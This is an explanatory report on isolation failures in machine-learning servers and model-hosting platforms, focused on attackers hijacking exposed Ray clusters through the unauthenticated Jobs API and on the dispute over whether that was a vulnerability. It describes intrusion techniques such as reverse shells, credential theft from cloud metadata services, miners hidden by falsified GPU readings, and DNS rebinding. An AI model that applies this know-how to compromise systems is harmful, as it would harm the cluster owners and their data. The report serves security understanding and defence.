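# Isolation failures in machine-learning infrastructure and model-hosting platforms

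## What is meant to isolate machine-learning servers and hosted models?

Machine-learning infrastructure consists of the servers and programs that teams use to train, track and deploy models. Many of these servers are designed to run code sent over a network. Model-hosting platforms offer a similar service to the public. They run models that customers upload, often with a program wrapped around them, on machines that also serve other customers. Isolation controls who may send code to such a machine and what that code can reach once it is running. If isolation is missing or fails, an outsider can gain remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

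### Four kinds of system

Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale, runs a Python program across a cluster of machines. It divides the work, decides which machine runs each part and recovers when a part fails. It comes with a web dashboard, a service that accepts jobs and a client for working with the cluster from a laptop. According to *Security*, Ray's own guidance, anyone who can connect to the ports of these services (numbered entry points at a network address) can run any code on the cluster. Ray's developers intend it to execute whatever it receives, be it "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". A rootkit is software for keeping hidden control of a machine, and an S3 bucket is a storage area in Amazon's cloud.

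Jupyter is notebook software used for much exploratory data work. The user types code into a web page, and a server runs it and shows the result underneath. The server can also open a terminal, where the user types commands to the machine itself. Jupyter's developers say, "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution."

MLflow mainly keeps records. Each training run sends its settings and results to MLflow's tracking server, which also gives the team access to the files the run produces, such as the finished model. MLflow's model registry numbers the versions of a model and lets the team attach an alias, such as "champion", to one of them. MLflow's developers suggest that production software load a model by its alias instead of its version number, so that the team can change the model in service by moving the alias.

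The tracking server holds credentials because it often fetches files from the team's cloud storage for users, using its own rights. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* explains that everyone with access to the server therefore shares its access to the stored files. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* shows that the server can also keep API keys, which are passwords that programs use for outside services.

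Model-hosting platforms run what the public uploads. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and about 1.5 million small applications, which it calls Spaces. Its *Docker Spaces* option lets users supply their own container, so a Space can run almost any program. Replicate turns an uploaded model into a service that other programs can call. Under Replicate's *Push your own model* instructions, the customer puts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in a folder with a Python file. The customer writes two functions in that file, one to load the model and one to answer requests. A tool called Cog then packs everything into a container, along with any system software the customer asks for, and sends it to Replicate. Even a weights file on its own can contain code if its author saved it in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Each customer is a tenant, one of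 many who share the platform's machines.

### Addresses, firewalls and logins

Before a program can accept connections, it has to choose an address to listen on. The narrowest choice is the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The widest is every network interface, meaning all of the machine's connections to networks. MLflow's server listens only on its own machine by default, so an administrator has to change a setting before colleagues elsewhere can use it. A server that listens on every interface is exposed to the internet only if the machine has an address that the internet can reach and the network in between lets the connection through.

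A firewall, a filter that admits or drops connections according to their addresses and ports, enforces that last condition. Firewalls can fail without anyone noticing. *Container Orchestration Honeypot* (Spahn, Hanke and colleagues, 2023) describes one such failure on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The administrator sets rules with UFW, the recommended tool, which writes them into the system's packet-filtering tables. Other applications can change the same tables directly, and UFW does not display those changes, so a port that looks closed to the administrator can be open to the internet. Attackers can find an exposed server quickly. The first ones reached the paper's honeypot, a decoy server that attracts and records attacks, within minutes of it going online.

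A login is a further layer. It can include authentication, which checks who is making a request, for example by password or token (a long random string that serves as a password). It can also include authorization, which checks what an identified user may do. Jupyter ships with token authentication on and authorization off, so anyone who gets past the login may do everything. MLflow requires no login unless an administrator starts the server with an extra option. Ray had no login of its own before version 2.52.0, and its developers still describe the new one as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

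An exposed server is one that anyone can reach from the public internet, whether or not it requires a login. An open server is an exposed server that accepts commands without a login. Connecting to the right port during an internet scan shows only that a server is exposed, so Spahn and colleagues sent each candidate a harmless request and checked the reply to see whether it was open. On one common service, a standard refusal code meant that the server required a login, while a list of its running programs meant that it was open.

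A system checks requests at its security boundary and trusts whatever is inside. Ray's developers put that boundary around the entire cluster and leave the checking to the network outside. In keeping with this design, the security firm Bishop Fox recommends that Ray users keep clusters in isolated networks and enter them through a bastion host, a guarded machine that serves as the way in. If people outside need the dashboard, a proxy can require them to log in first.

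### Containers, pods and nodes

A hosting platform serves customers it does not know, so it cannot rely on keeping strangers out and must separate customers inside the machine. It usually does this with containers. A container is a packaged program that runs apart from others but shares the machine's operating-system kernel, the core software that controls memory, files and devices.

Linux creates much of this separation with namespaces. A namespace gives a group of running programs its own view of one kind of resource. Programs in a network namespace, for example, have their own interfaces, ports and loopback address. MLflow's server typically has to listen on every interface when it runs in a container, because only programs in the same namespace can connect to its loopback address. The administrator then depends on the other layers to keep outsiders away. If two containers share a network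 namespace, each can connect to the other's services that listen only on loopback, and a container with enough privileges can read or alter the other's traffic.

Because containers on a machine share one kernel, a flaw in the kernel can let a program out of its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives stronger separation, but is usually somewhat slower. Giving a container too many privileges can also break its isolation, even without a flaw. Docker, the most widely used container software, was designed around a background service with full administrator rights. Spahn and colleagues explain that an attacker who can send commands to that service can then attack the host machine, though Docker does not expose the service to the network by default. Since December 2020, Docker has also had a mode that runs without those rights, but it takes extra work to install and lacks some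 features.

Operators commonly use Kubernetes to manage large numbers of containers. A pod is a group of containers that run together, and a node is the machine they run on. Containers in the same pod share a network namespace. Pods in the same cluster can normally connect to each other, even across nodes, unless the operator adds rules to prevent it. Administrators send commands to a central server, and an agent on each node, the kubelet, carries them out. Passwords should be stored in objects called Secrets. Spahn and colleagues report that some users instead write them directly into a pod's configuration. Anyone who connects to a read-only port on the kubelet may then be able to see them.

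### The identity a machine carries

A program in the cloud often needs storage or a database, and the cloud provider has to know which resources the program may use. An administrator can store a permanent password on the machine or give the machine its own identity. In Amazon's cloud, this identity is an IAM role, a named set of permissions that an administrator attaches to the machine. MLflow can get its storage permissions from such a role, without a password in its own settings.

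A cloud machine's metadata service is an internal address that provides the machine's details and temporary credentials. A program sends an ordinary web request to that address, receives a set of keys that expire after some hours, and uses them to sign its requests to the storage service. The metadata service responds because the request came from the machine, and it generally has no way to identify which program sent the request or who wrote that program. A stranger who can run one command on the machine can therefore request the same keys and, in many setups, use them from elsewhere until they expire. The damage depends on the permissions attached to the keys, which may cover all of a company's data and models.

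Some attacks don't require running code on the machine. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker tricks a server into sending requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach directly, and the metadata service is a common target. Amazon's newer version of the service requires a program to obtain a session token first, using a kind of request that an attacker often cannot make a tricked server send. Code already running on the machine can usually still obtain the token.

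Kubernetes complicates isolation because pods from several tenants may share a node. Unless the operator blocks access, a pod may be able to get the node's credentials from its metadata service. The node needs rights that no tenant should have, such as permission to join the cluster and to download the container images of every customer whose pods it may run.

### An open server and a broken compartment

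Suppose a team starts Ray on rented cloud machines and lets the dashboard listen on every network interface, with no firewall, so that everyone can follow the work from home. A stranger scanning the internet finds the dashboard and submits a job. Ray runs it without asking for an account, as it would for anyone who could connect. The ShadowRay attacks on Ray clusters followed this pattern.

Suppose a customer of a hosting platform uploads a model with some extra code in it, and the platform runs the model in a container. The extra code requests the node's credentials from the metadata service and uses them to read other customers' models. This is cross-tenant access, which occurs when one customer reads or changes what belongs to another. The fault lay in what the code could reach, and a stricter login would not have helped because the attacker was a legitimate customer who was allowed to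 run code.

The same software can be vulnerable to both failures. Ray can schedule several jobs on a cluster but does not isolate them from each other, and its developers tell users to run separate clusters for workloads that need isolation. A company that put rival customers on one Ray cluster would have a cross-tenant problem no matter how good its firewall was.

### Vulnerability records and kinds of fault

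A CVE record is a numbered public entry for a reported software vulnerability. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards institute NIST, outlines the system. The nonprofit MITRE has maintained the list since 1999, and authorized organizations around the world, many of them software makers, also assign numbers. An entry can be tagged "disputed" if the software's maker or another authority challenges it. Objections can also appear in an entry's text. *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source flaws, includes Anyscale's view that the report is irrelevant.

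That entry also has a severity score of 9.8 on the 0-to-10 scale of CVSS, a common scoring scheme. Recent versions of CVSS label scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or more "critical". NIST states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The basic score reflects the flaw itself, including how easily an attacker can use it and how much harm could follow, but not how many machines have the flaw or whether anyone is attacking them.

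Scorers can also disagree widely. In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, a program that handles vulnerability reports, published *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability*, about the default password for MLflow's optional login. OSV's CVE entry with that title (2026) has a score of 7.3, and a second OSV entry with the same title (2026) has 9.8. Both scorers rated the attack as easy to carry out remotely without an account. The scores differ only because one scorer rated the harm low and the other rated it high. Such second opinions will become rarer, because in April NIST (2026) stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter had already supplied one. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

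A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting introduced by the people running a system, such as turning off Jupyter's login on a public machine. An insecure default is an unsafe setting that the product came with. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) recommends counting an insecure default as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented change from the default by an authorized user. The CVE Program has since replaced that edition with *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*.

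GCVE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* is defined more narrowly, as a default that the maker expects the installer to change and that is unsafe if left unchanged. MLflow's default password fits well, since the developers advised administrators to replace it. A listening address can also qualify. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident center, lists a record for the web server Algernon, one of whose services listened on every interface by default on Linux and macOS until a later version fixed it. The word "insecure" is hard to apply because a setting that is harmless on a private network may be disastrous on a public one, and makers and critics can disagree about which network to judge it by.

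A novel exploit is an attack through a flaw that the system's makers did not know about and that correct settings would not have closed. An attack that combines several weak settings may take great skill, but it is not a novel exploit. An attack on a flaw with a published fix does not count either, even if the server's owner never installed the fix.

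## How did attackers take over Ray clusters?

Attackers took over Ray clusters by submitting jobs to them. Teams monitor a cluster through a web dashboard, which normally uses port 8265. Programs submit jobs through the Jobs API, which uses the same port. A job request is a web request that contains a command. Ray runs the command on a machine in the cluster, stores what it prints, and lists the job and its output on the dashboard.

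The clusters that attackers hit had no login, so anyone who could reach the port could remotely run code on at least one machine. An attacker who controls one job doesn't need to break into a second machine, because a running job can list the cluster's machines and have Ray's scheduler start more work on any of them. The job also runs with the same rights as Ray itself, so it can read Ray's environment variables, where teams often keep passwords.

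Anyscale regards this as intended behavior on a trusted network, but many teams put their dashboards on the open internet. Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, found part of the cause in ready-made deployment files on GitHub. These files left the dashboard listening on every network interface and forwarded its port without restriction. Ray's own Kubernetes guide also encouraged listening on every interface. Oligo's researchers talked to people in the industry who didn't know the dashboard had a Jobs API.

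### The first campaign

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but disputed the fifth, the missing check on job requests (CVE-2023-48022). In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers were using this flaw to take over clusters. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay because many scanning tools skip disputed entries, which hides the flaw from their users.

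The company had a commercial interest in arguing that tools that examine code before it runs could not find the flaw, because its own product watches code while it runs. Its evidence for individual break-ins is still good, since much of it comes from the victims' dashboards, which showed the attackers' jobs and their output.

The oldest trace is a job from September 5, 2023, that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine out to the attacker, who can then run commands on that machine. Attackers like reverse shells because firewalls usually restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones. The first mining program the researchers noticed arrived on February 21, 2024. Public scanning records showed that the address involved had accepted connections on the relevant port since September 5. An open port does not prove a break-in, so the recorded shell is better evidence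 that attacks began before the flaw became public. Oligo Security says the attacks lasted at least seven months, though September 5 to any day in March is slightly less.

Some attackers first tested whether they could run commands by submitting a job with disguised Python code. The code looked up a domain name belonging to Interactsh, a free service that security testers use to learn whether a remote machine has made a connection. The attackers learned from the lookup that their command had run and at which address. Other jobs opened reverse shells or downloaded a script meant to gain root, the account with full rights over a machine. None of the 59 antivirus engines on the VirusTotal website flagged that script. Many of the clusters already ran with root rights, so attackers didn't need the script there.

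Most of the clusters that the researchers identified already contained a reverse shell or a cryptocurrency miner, a program that earns digital coins through heavy computation. Mining suits hijacked machine-learning hardware because someone else pays for the electricity and the expensive graphics processors (GPUs). The attackers used XMRig, a common mining program, and several others. They ran some copies in memory without saving a file to disk.

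The clusters also held credentials for many other systems. The researchers found passwords for production databases, access to cloud accounts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Lambda Labs, and private SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines without a password. They also found tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. A thief can use an OpenAI token to spend the victim's credit, a Stripe token to drain the victim's payment account, and a Slack token to read a company's messages. The Hugging Face tokens allowed changes to existing models, so a thief could have replaced a model with a malicious version and reached everyone who downloaded it. In one case, the program that manages Ray under Kubernetes had administrator rights over the Kubernetes system.

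The job histories show attackers reading the file of password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores login passwords. For most of the other credentials, Oligo Security shows only that attackers could have taken them, and it gives no example of a drained Stripe account or a replaced model. The victims would still have to treat all of these credentials as stolen, because they could not know what someone with a reverse shell had read.

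### How large was the first campaign?

The totals in Oligo Security's account are less reliable than its examples. Oligo first reports that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers, but later counts hundreds of compromised clusters. Both numbers could be right because a cluster contains many nodes, but a cluster usually exposes only one dashboard to the internet, so hundreds of clusters would not usually account for thousands of exposed servers. The company may have mixed the servers it saw exposed with those it saw compromised. Hundreds of clusters is the safer figure because it describes what the researchers said they had found.

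The company also estimated that the machines attackers might have compromised were worth almost a billion US dollars. It based this on a rental price of up to $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour, for one of the most powerful machines in Amazon's cloud. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year or roughly 2,000 for seven months. The company stated neither the number of machines nor the period. One compromised machine that it pictured had A6000 GPUs, which rent for far less than the chips in Amazon's most powerful machines. The average price was probably much lower, in which case it would have taken many more machines to reach a billion dollars.

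Even a correct total would measure the cost of renting the hardware, not anyone's losses. The owners lost computing time, paid for the cleanup and may have lost data. The attackers earned only the value of the coins they mined, which is normally a small part of the rental price. The researchers found that one attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216, in the top 5%, in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. The ranking doesn't show how many machines were mining for that account.

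MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalog of attack methods, classifies a published account of the campaign and adds no evidence of its own. It dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists the reverse shells, the theft of password hashes and the mining. It cites the same reference for each of these statements, and its wording closely follows Oligo Security's. Independent evidence of attacks through the Jobs API came later, from other companies.

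### ShadowRay 2.0

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which the same company found in early November 2025. The attackers called themselves IronErn440, and the two researchers thought they were newcomers. By the company's count, the number of exposed Ray servers had grown from a few thousand to more than 230,000 between the two campaigns, though some of these were honeypots.

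The attackers found open servers by sending a small job to a large number of addresses. The job contained a command that told the receiving machine to contact an Interactsh address they were watching. Only a machine that accepted the job would call back. Each callback therefore identified an open server and proved that the attack worked on it, which a port scan would not do.

The attackers then submitted larger jobs that opened reverse shells and searched for credentials. One shell stayed open for 22 hours. When a job failed, Ray's dashboard displayed the error message, and the job histories show how the attackers corrected their next attempt. Some of their scripts looked for machines with at least four processor cores, a minimum they later raised to eight. They labeled machines with eight or more cores and root access "VERY GOOD BOY".

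To reach the rest of a cluster, the attackers asked Ray for a list of all working nodes and submitted a job for each one. They used a scheduler option that ties a job to a particular machine, which engineers normally use to place work where it runs best. This took only a few lines of routine Python, whereas moving between machines on an ordinary company network usually requires another password or another flaw to exploit.

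Another script counted the cluster's processors and GPUs, then requested 60% of them for a further job that would take over the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz summarize this as limiting processor use to about 60% to avoid detection, but in their example, a cluster of more than a thousand nodes, the attackers' work ran at 100% of processor capacity on 60% of the cluster. Ray uses the requested amount to decide where a job fits and does not limit the program to that amount afterward. An administrator looking at the whole cluster might have seen spare capacity, but anyone who checked an affected node would have found it completely busy.

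The researchers value that cluster at $4 million a year in one passage and at more than $3 million in another. Either figure works out to no more than about $4,000 a year per node, while the 2024 estimate used a top price of $858,480. At that top price, 1,165 machines would be worth a billion dollars, but at $4,000 each they would be worth less than $5 million. One cluster of cheap machines is not enough to correct the total for hundreds of others, but the gap shows how much that total depends on the chosen price.

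Lumelsky and Elbaz think that a large language model wrote much of the code. The scripts had thorough explanatory comments and printed messages that served no purpose. One comment seemed to answer a specific request to suppress warnings, and a later version included a long changelog with words in capital letters. People can write this way too, but malware authors seldom document their work so carefully. The inference is plausible, but it does little to explain how the attackers got in, since they did that with demonstration code that other people had already published.

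Once inside, the attackers set machines to download and run a script every 15 minutes. They kept the script on GitLab, another code-sharing site, so a change to one file could soon reach all of the infected clusters. They also added their own SSH keys and gave the miner names that resembled ordinary parts of Linux. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed GPU use at 0% while programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, which the researchers took as a sign of a hidden miner. Machines that appeared to be in China received a separate version that downloaded its files through servers reachable from there.

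Several groups were competing for the same clusters. The attackers' scripts stopped programs with the names of known miners and any program that used more than a quarter of the processor, except their own miner. They also blocked connections to rival mining pools and added firewall rules to keep other intruders from returning. The processor-use rule did not distinguish a rival's miner from the owner's training run, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the scripts often stopped legitimate work.

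The attackers used some machines to flood websites with connections. They targeted a port that mining pools often use, so they may have been attacking competitors. They also stole a login with full rights over a production database. One server had access to a compressed 240-gigabyte archive of a company's code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that it would unpack to petabytes, but that would require compression of more than 4,000 to 1, far beyond what is normal for code or model weights.

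Infected clusters then sent the test job to other Ray dashboards around the world. In the researchers' outline, the attacker sees the callback and sends the full set of scripts, and the new victim then joins the search. The researchers call this a self-propagating worm, meaning a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but the spread was only partly automatic if the attacker had to act before the scripts were sent. The spread still gave the attackers more scanning capacity with each new victim and made the scans harder to trace to them.

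Removing the attackers' accounts interrupted the campaign only briefly. GitLab took down their account on November 5, 2025, after the company reported it, and a replacement on GitHub went live on November 10. GitHub blocked that one on November 17, and the attackers opened another within two hours, so quickly that the researchers suspected automation. Each removal cut off a source of scripts but left the Ray servers open, so the attackers could submit jobs that pointed to a new source.

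The attackers got in through Ray's Jobs API, which required no login and was working as its developers intended. This flaw had been public for two years, so they did not need a new exploit. Some of their later tools took more skill, including a custom program that made requests directly to the operating system to avoid security software, but they used these only after they had gained access.

### Who was behind it, and who else saw it?

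In August 2026, *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) named TeamPCP as the likely culprit. This criminal group had become known for compromising widely used software, including the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to language models. This time the company's evidence included login data from GitLab, and both GitLab and the security firm Mandiant reviewed the work.

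One IP address received reverse shells from a hijacked Ray cluster between October 15 and November 2, 2025. From November 2 to 4, someone used the same address to log in to the GitLab account that held the campaign's scripts. Mascellino (2026), in *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*, calls the GitLab data the most direct evidence in the investigation. The data strongly suggests that the same people controlled the Ray clusters and the account.

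The connection to TeamPCP depends more on shared web domains, file paths and a control server, which sends instructions to infected machines. TeamPCP's GitHub account listed one of those domains as its official website. Related groups can share or inherit these, and Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that they cannot tell a renamed group from closely cooperating ones. The new evidence also leaves the start of the campaign uncertain. In 2025 they thought it might have been active since September 2024, but the earliest Ray command in their later timeline is from July 26, 2025. *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports the arrest of two alleged TeamPCP members in Australia.

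Morag (2026), a researcher at the threat-intelligence firm Flare, had already described similar attacks in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, which analyzed the scripts that TeamPCP used in December 2025. One script scanned large blocks of addresses for Docker and Ray servers that accepted commands without a login. When it found an open Ray dashboard, it submitted a job that installed further malware. Because the script found, tested and infected servers automatically, the word "worm" fits it better than it fits ShadowRay 2.0 as outlined.

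The main control server in Morag's investigation was also on the list of attacker addresses that Lumelsky and Elbaz had published in November 2025. This overlap, found by a company with its own data, supports their account but not their estimates of scale. Morag counted 185 compromised servers while studying the attacks on Docker, so that count can't be used to estimate how many Ray clusters were compromised. Morag also found little technically new in the campaign. The group had copied and lightly changed much of its code, probably with help from AI, and succeeded by automating old methods on a large scale.

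### A rival worm

On April 28, 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a script that was part of a worm, which they analyze in SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*. The script first removed TeamPCP's tools from the machine it ran on. It then installed Python if necessary, downloaded six program files and arranged for the worm to keep running. The worm then sent its operator a report through the messaging service Telegram that recorded whether it had replaced TeamPCP.

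PCPJack was designed to steal credentials. It collected passwords from configuration files and environment variables, along with SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It searched the history of code repositories for secrets that programmers had deleted. It also requested the machine's cloud credentials from Amazon's metadata service, but this worked only if the owner had not made the newer version of that service mandatory.

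The worm attacked Ray in two ways. One part downloaded the address ranges of the large cloud providers and looked for ports used by Ray, Docker and other services. When an address responded, it scanned the surrounding block of 256 addresses. If it found an open Ray dashboard, it submitted a job that installed the worm. Another part looked for port 8265 on the victim's internal network and sent Ray a job that gathered credentials and installed the worm.

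A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't stop the internal attack. Suppose a company hides its Ray cluster from the internet but runs a public website on another machine that can reach it. The PCPJack worm could enter that machine through one of five known flaws in web software, then submit a job to Ray from there. Ray would run the job because the request came from the trusted side of its security boundary. The worm included no exploit for a flaw in Ray because an open Jobs API made one unnecessary.

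SentinelLABS considers it unusual for this kind of attack that PCPJack had no mining program, and thinks its operator meant to make money from fraud, spam, extortion or the sale of stolen access. Cluster owners therefore lose a useful warning sign, because a miner keeps processors busy for days. A job that copies passwords can finish before anyone looks at the dashboard.

SentinelLABS did not publish a victim count, so the worm's reach is unknown. Its researchers suspected that a former TeamPCP member had built the worm, because many of the targets matched the group's early campaigns, but they conceded that they had no evidence of a link. SentinelOne also sells security software, though its findings come from the attackers' own files and show a second group using the Jobs API in the same way.

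### Hidden miners and attacks through a browser

Attackers continued to mine cryptocurrency on Ray clusters and got better at hiding it. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion that Elastic Security Labs, the research group of another security vendor, observed in late October 2026. The attackers entered through an exposed Ray job agent, the component that handles submitted jobs. They first ran a job that listed the GPUs and sent the list to an outside server. They then used a second job to open a reverse shell, and added an SSH key so that they could return.

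The attackers got in essentially the same way as in 2023. After gaining root, they installed a rootkit that hid selected files and programs, and placed it in the files Linux loads at the start of the boot process so it could return after a restart. They also altered the NVIDIA software that supplies GPU readings to monitoring tools. It reported 0% GPU use, with invented temperatures of 36 to 46 degrees Celsius and a power draw of 100 to 200 watts, so the card would have looked idle to an administrator checking for a hidden miner. During ShadowRay 2.0, a mismatch between GPU use and memory had pointed to a hidden miner, but here the attackers falsified the readings at their source.

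Attackers also found a way to reach Ray on machines that accept no connections from the internet. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers were exploiting a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593. The victim is typically a developer who runs Ray on a personal machine for testing. When the developer visits a malicious website, or a harmless one that shows a malicious advertisement, code on the page makes the browser send commands to Ray.

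Browsers normally limit what a website's code can do with other addresses, but the attackers get around this with DNS rebinding. They let the page load from their own server, then change the address behind the site's name to that of the developer's machine. Because the name is the same, the browser treats Ray as part of the website. Ray tried to block browsers by refusing requests whose User-Agent header, the text that identifies the sending program, began with "Mozilla", but attackers could evade that check in Firefox and Safari.

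Having Ray listen only on the loopback address does not protect against this attack, because the browser runs on the same machine. The attack can also reach other Ray servers on the developer's network. Unlike the open Jobs API, this flaw has an agreed fix, which came with Ray 2.52.0. The flaw had been public since November 2025. In August 2026, attacks prompted CISA to issue a warning and give US federal agencies three days to deal with the flaw. Those attacks could succeed only against people still running a version older than 2.52.0.

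## Was Ray's missing login a vulnerability?

The attackers who took over Ray clusters used the Jobs API as its developers had built it. Anyscale therefore denies that the missing login was a vulnerability, while the Bishop Fox researchers who reported it rated it critical. Although the two sides agree on nearly every technical fact, they disagree about whether Ray should check who is sending it code, and about who is at fault when a stranger can send it code.

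### The 2023 disclosures

Bishop Fox found its first flaw in Ray on August 22, 2023, and reported three flaws to Anyscale six days later. Protect AI, which runs the bug-bounty site huntr, had already told Anyscale about two of them. Sierra Haex, whom Oligo Security credits as one of the discoverers, reported the missing login through huntr. Protect AI published its findings on November 16, and Bishop Fox followed on November 27. Together the reports led to five CVE records.

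Anyscale fixed four of the five flaws, all four of them common programming errors. *CVE-2023-6019*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the dashboard that let an attacker run operating-system commands by putting them in one part of a web address. Another flaw, CVE-2023-6021, let an attacker use a log-reading feature to read any file the feature had permission to open. Bishop Fox used it to fetch the private SSH key that Ray uses to connect its machines, then logged in with the key.

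CVE-2023-48023 was a server-side request forgery flaw in Ray's dashboard. Researchers at Bishop Fox used it to make the dashboard request credentials from Amazon's metadata service. By default, those credentials gave full permissions over the owner's virtual machines and storage in Amazon's cloud, so the researchers could change an existing machine's startup settings and gain root on it.

The fifth record, CVE-2023-48022, covers the missing login. Bishop Fox ran commands through the dashboard's port and through a separate port used by Ray Client, the service for working from a laptop. Someone else had told Protect AI about a third route on another port. Ray's documentation described an optional mode in which programs identify themselves with certificates. Even with that mode on, the researchers found no way to give users different rights, so a team could not let a colleague watch jobs without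 also letting that colleague run them.

Not all security specialists sided with the researchers. Huntr closed the reports about the missing login because Anyscale said the behavior was intended. Protect AI (2023) listed the command-injection flaw among its top findings but, as Bishop Fox pointed out, did not call the missing login a vulnerability. Protect AI still released a module for Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, that exploits the missing login. Rapid7's *Ray Agent Job RCE*, the toolkit's page for a module of this kind, describes the behavior as "intended functionality".

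### Anyscale's argument

Anyscale replied on November 30 in a blog post, *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Its main argument has four steps:

- Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it.
- Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so users must keep untrusted machines from connecting.
- Anyone who can send the dashboard a request is already inside that boundary and may run code.
- A request that runs code therefore gives its sender no new privilege.

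Anyscale concluded that the missing login was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". It accepted that the other four flaws were bugs but, by the same reasoning, denied that they were vulnerabilities. An attacker who could send the dashboard a malformed web address could just as easily have submitted a job.

That reasoning depends on every service in the cluster being equally open. Suppose a company put a filter in front of Ray that let staff read logs but blocked job requests. The log-reading flaw would then have let them read files, including the SSH key, that they could not otherwise reach.

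Anyscale also feared that users would trust a login too much and neglect the network around the cluster, which would leave them with only "the facade of security". It conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login in a future version as defense in depth, meaning an extra layer in case another one fails, but it gave no date. By March 2024, according to Oligo Security, Anyscale was describing the missing login as technical debt and saying that a fix would be complicated and might break existing programs. Ray added the login in version 2.52.0, about two years after the promise.

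### How well does the argument hold up?

Software that runs code on request can still require a login. Jupyter, for example, executes whatever its user types, and it ships with a token login. Anyscale could answer that a notebook usually serves one person at a browser, while the machines in a Ray cluster constantly send each other work and data. That difference helps explain why traffic between the machines had no login. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of one on the Jobs API, because people and their programs use that API to submit work from outside the cluster.

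A boundary outside the cluster can work well, but only if the people setting up the cluster know they have to build it. Ray's security guidance assigns this job to "platform providers", who supply the machines and the network. In a small team, the engineer who writes the code may also be the platform provider, and may have started from a GitHub template. Even people in the industry did not know that the dashboard had a Jobs API, so an engineer could easily mistake the dashboard for a status page and see little harm in leaving it open.

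Anyscale says its documentation covered this. By November 28, 2023, the documentation did include a rule about running Ray in a safe network, which Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023) quoted that day. However, Bishop Fox reports that Anyscale added warnings about exposed services after the disclosure, which suggests that the earlier text was not prominent enough. The oldest recorded attack, on September 5, came before those warnings.

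The weakest step in the argument is the claim that anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the boundary. It assumes that only people who should be able to connect can do so. A stranger who finds an open dashboard has no rights in the company that owns it, but can immediately run code on its machines. The claim that a request brings no new privilege is true of a cluster whose operator followed Anyscale's rule, but not of the open servers in the ShadowRay attacks.

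Anyscale doesn't treat every request from inside the network as legitimate. It fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that let a malicious website send jobs from a trusted machine through a developer's browser. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU119863 Improper authentication in Ray* (2025) traces the flaw to improper authentication in the same Jobs API.

Anyscale's worry about false assurance was better founded. Bishop Fox had found more than one port that accepted commands. According to Ray's guidance, the software also widely uses cloudpickle, a relative of pickle, to pass objects around, which gives an attacker another way to run code. A password only on the dashboard would have left the other routes open, and a team that relied on it might well have skipped the firewall.

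But many teams had already skipped the firewall, even without a login to reassure them. The same guidance recommends a proxy with its own login for people who need the dashboard from outside, so Anyscale must have objected to building a login into Ray rather than to logins in general. A login on the dashboard's port would at least have blocked the jobs that attackers sent there, although some attackers would probably have tried the other ports next.

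The attacks show that the danger was real, but not that the code malfunctioned. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* quotes an Anyscale spokesperson in March 2024 as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no Anyscale customer had reported related malicious activity. That is weak evidence about the many teams that run the free software without being Anyscale customers. A day after Oligo Security published its report, Anyscale released a tool to help users find out whether they had accidentally exposed a cluster. TechTarget calls it an authentication tool, but Anyscale says it checks a cluster's configuration.

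### Did the dashboard listen on every interface?

Anyscale could hardly have blamed users for unauthorized access if Ray had exposed its dashboard by default. Oligo Security writes that the dashboard "always binds on 0.0.0.0", which means every network interface. Ray's *Cluster Management CLI*, the reference for the command that starts Ray, contradicts this. In April 2024, weeks after Oligo's report, it listed the loopback address as the default and every interface as an alternative. A user who started Ray directly on a laptop with the default settings got a dashboard that only programs on that laptop could reach.

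Oligo made the claim while discussing deployment files on GitHub. It may be true of those files, but it is wrong about Ray itself. Still, Ray's instructions led many users away from the safe default. According to Ray's dashboard page, anyone running Ray in a Docker container had to set the address themselves, and the page's example used every interface. This is usual for a server in a container. It removed one of the barriers between the dashboard and the internet, though it did not expose the dashboard by itself.

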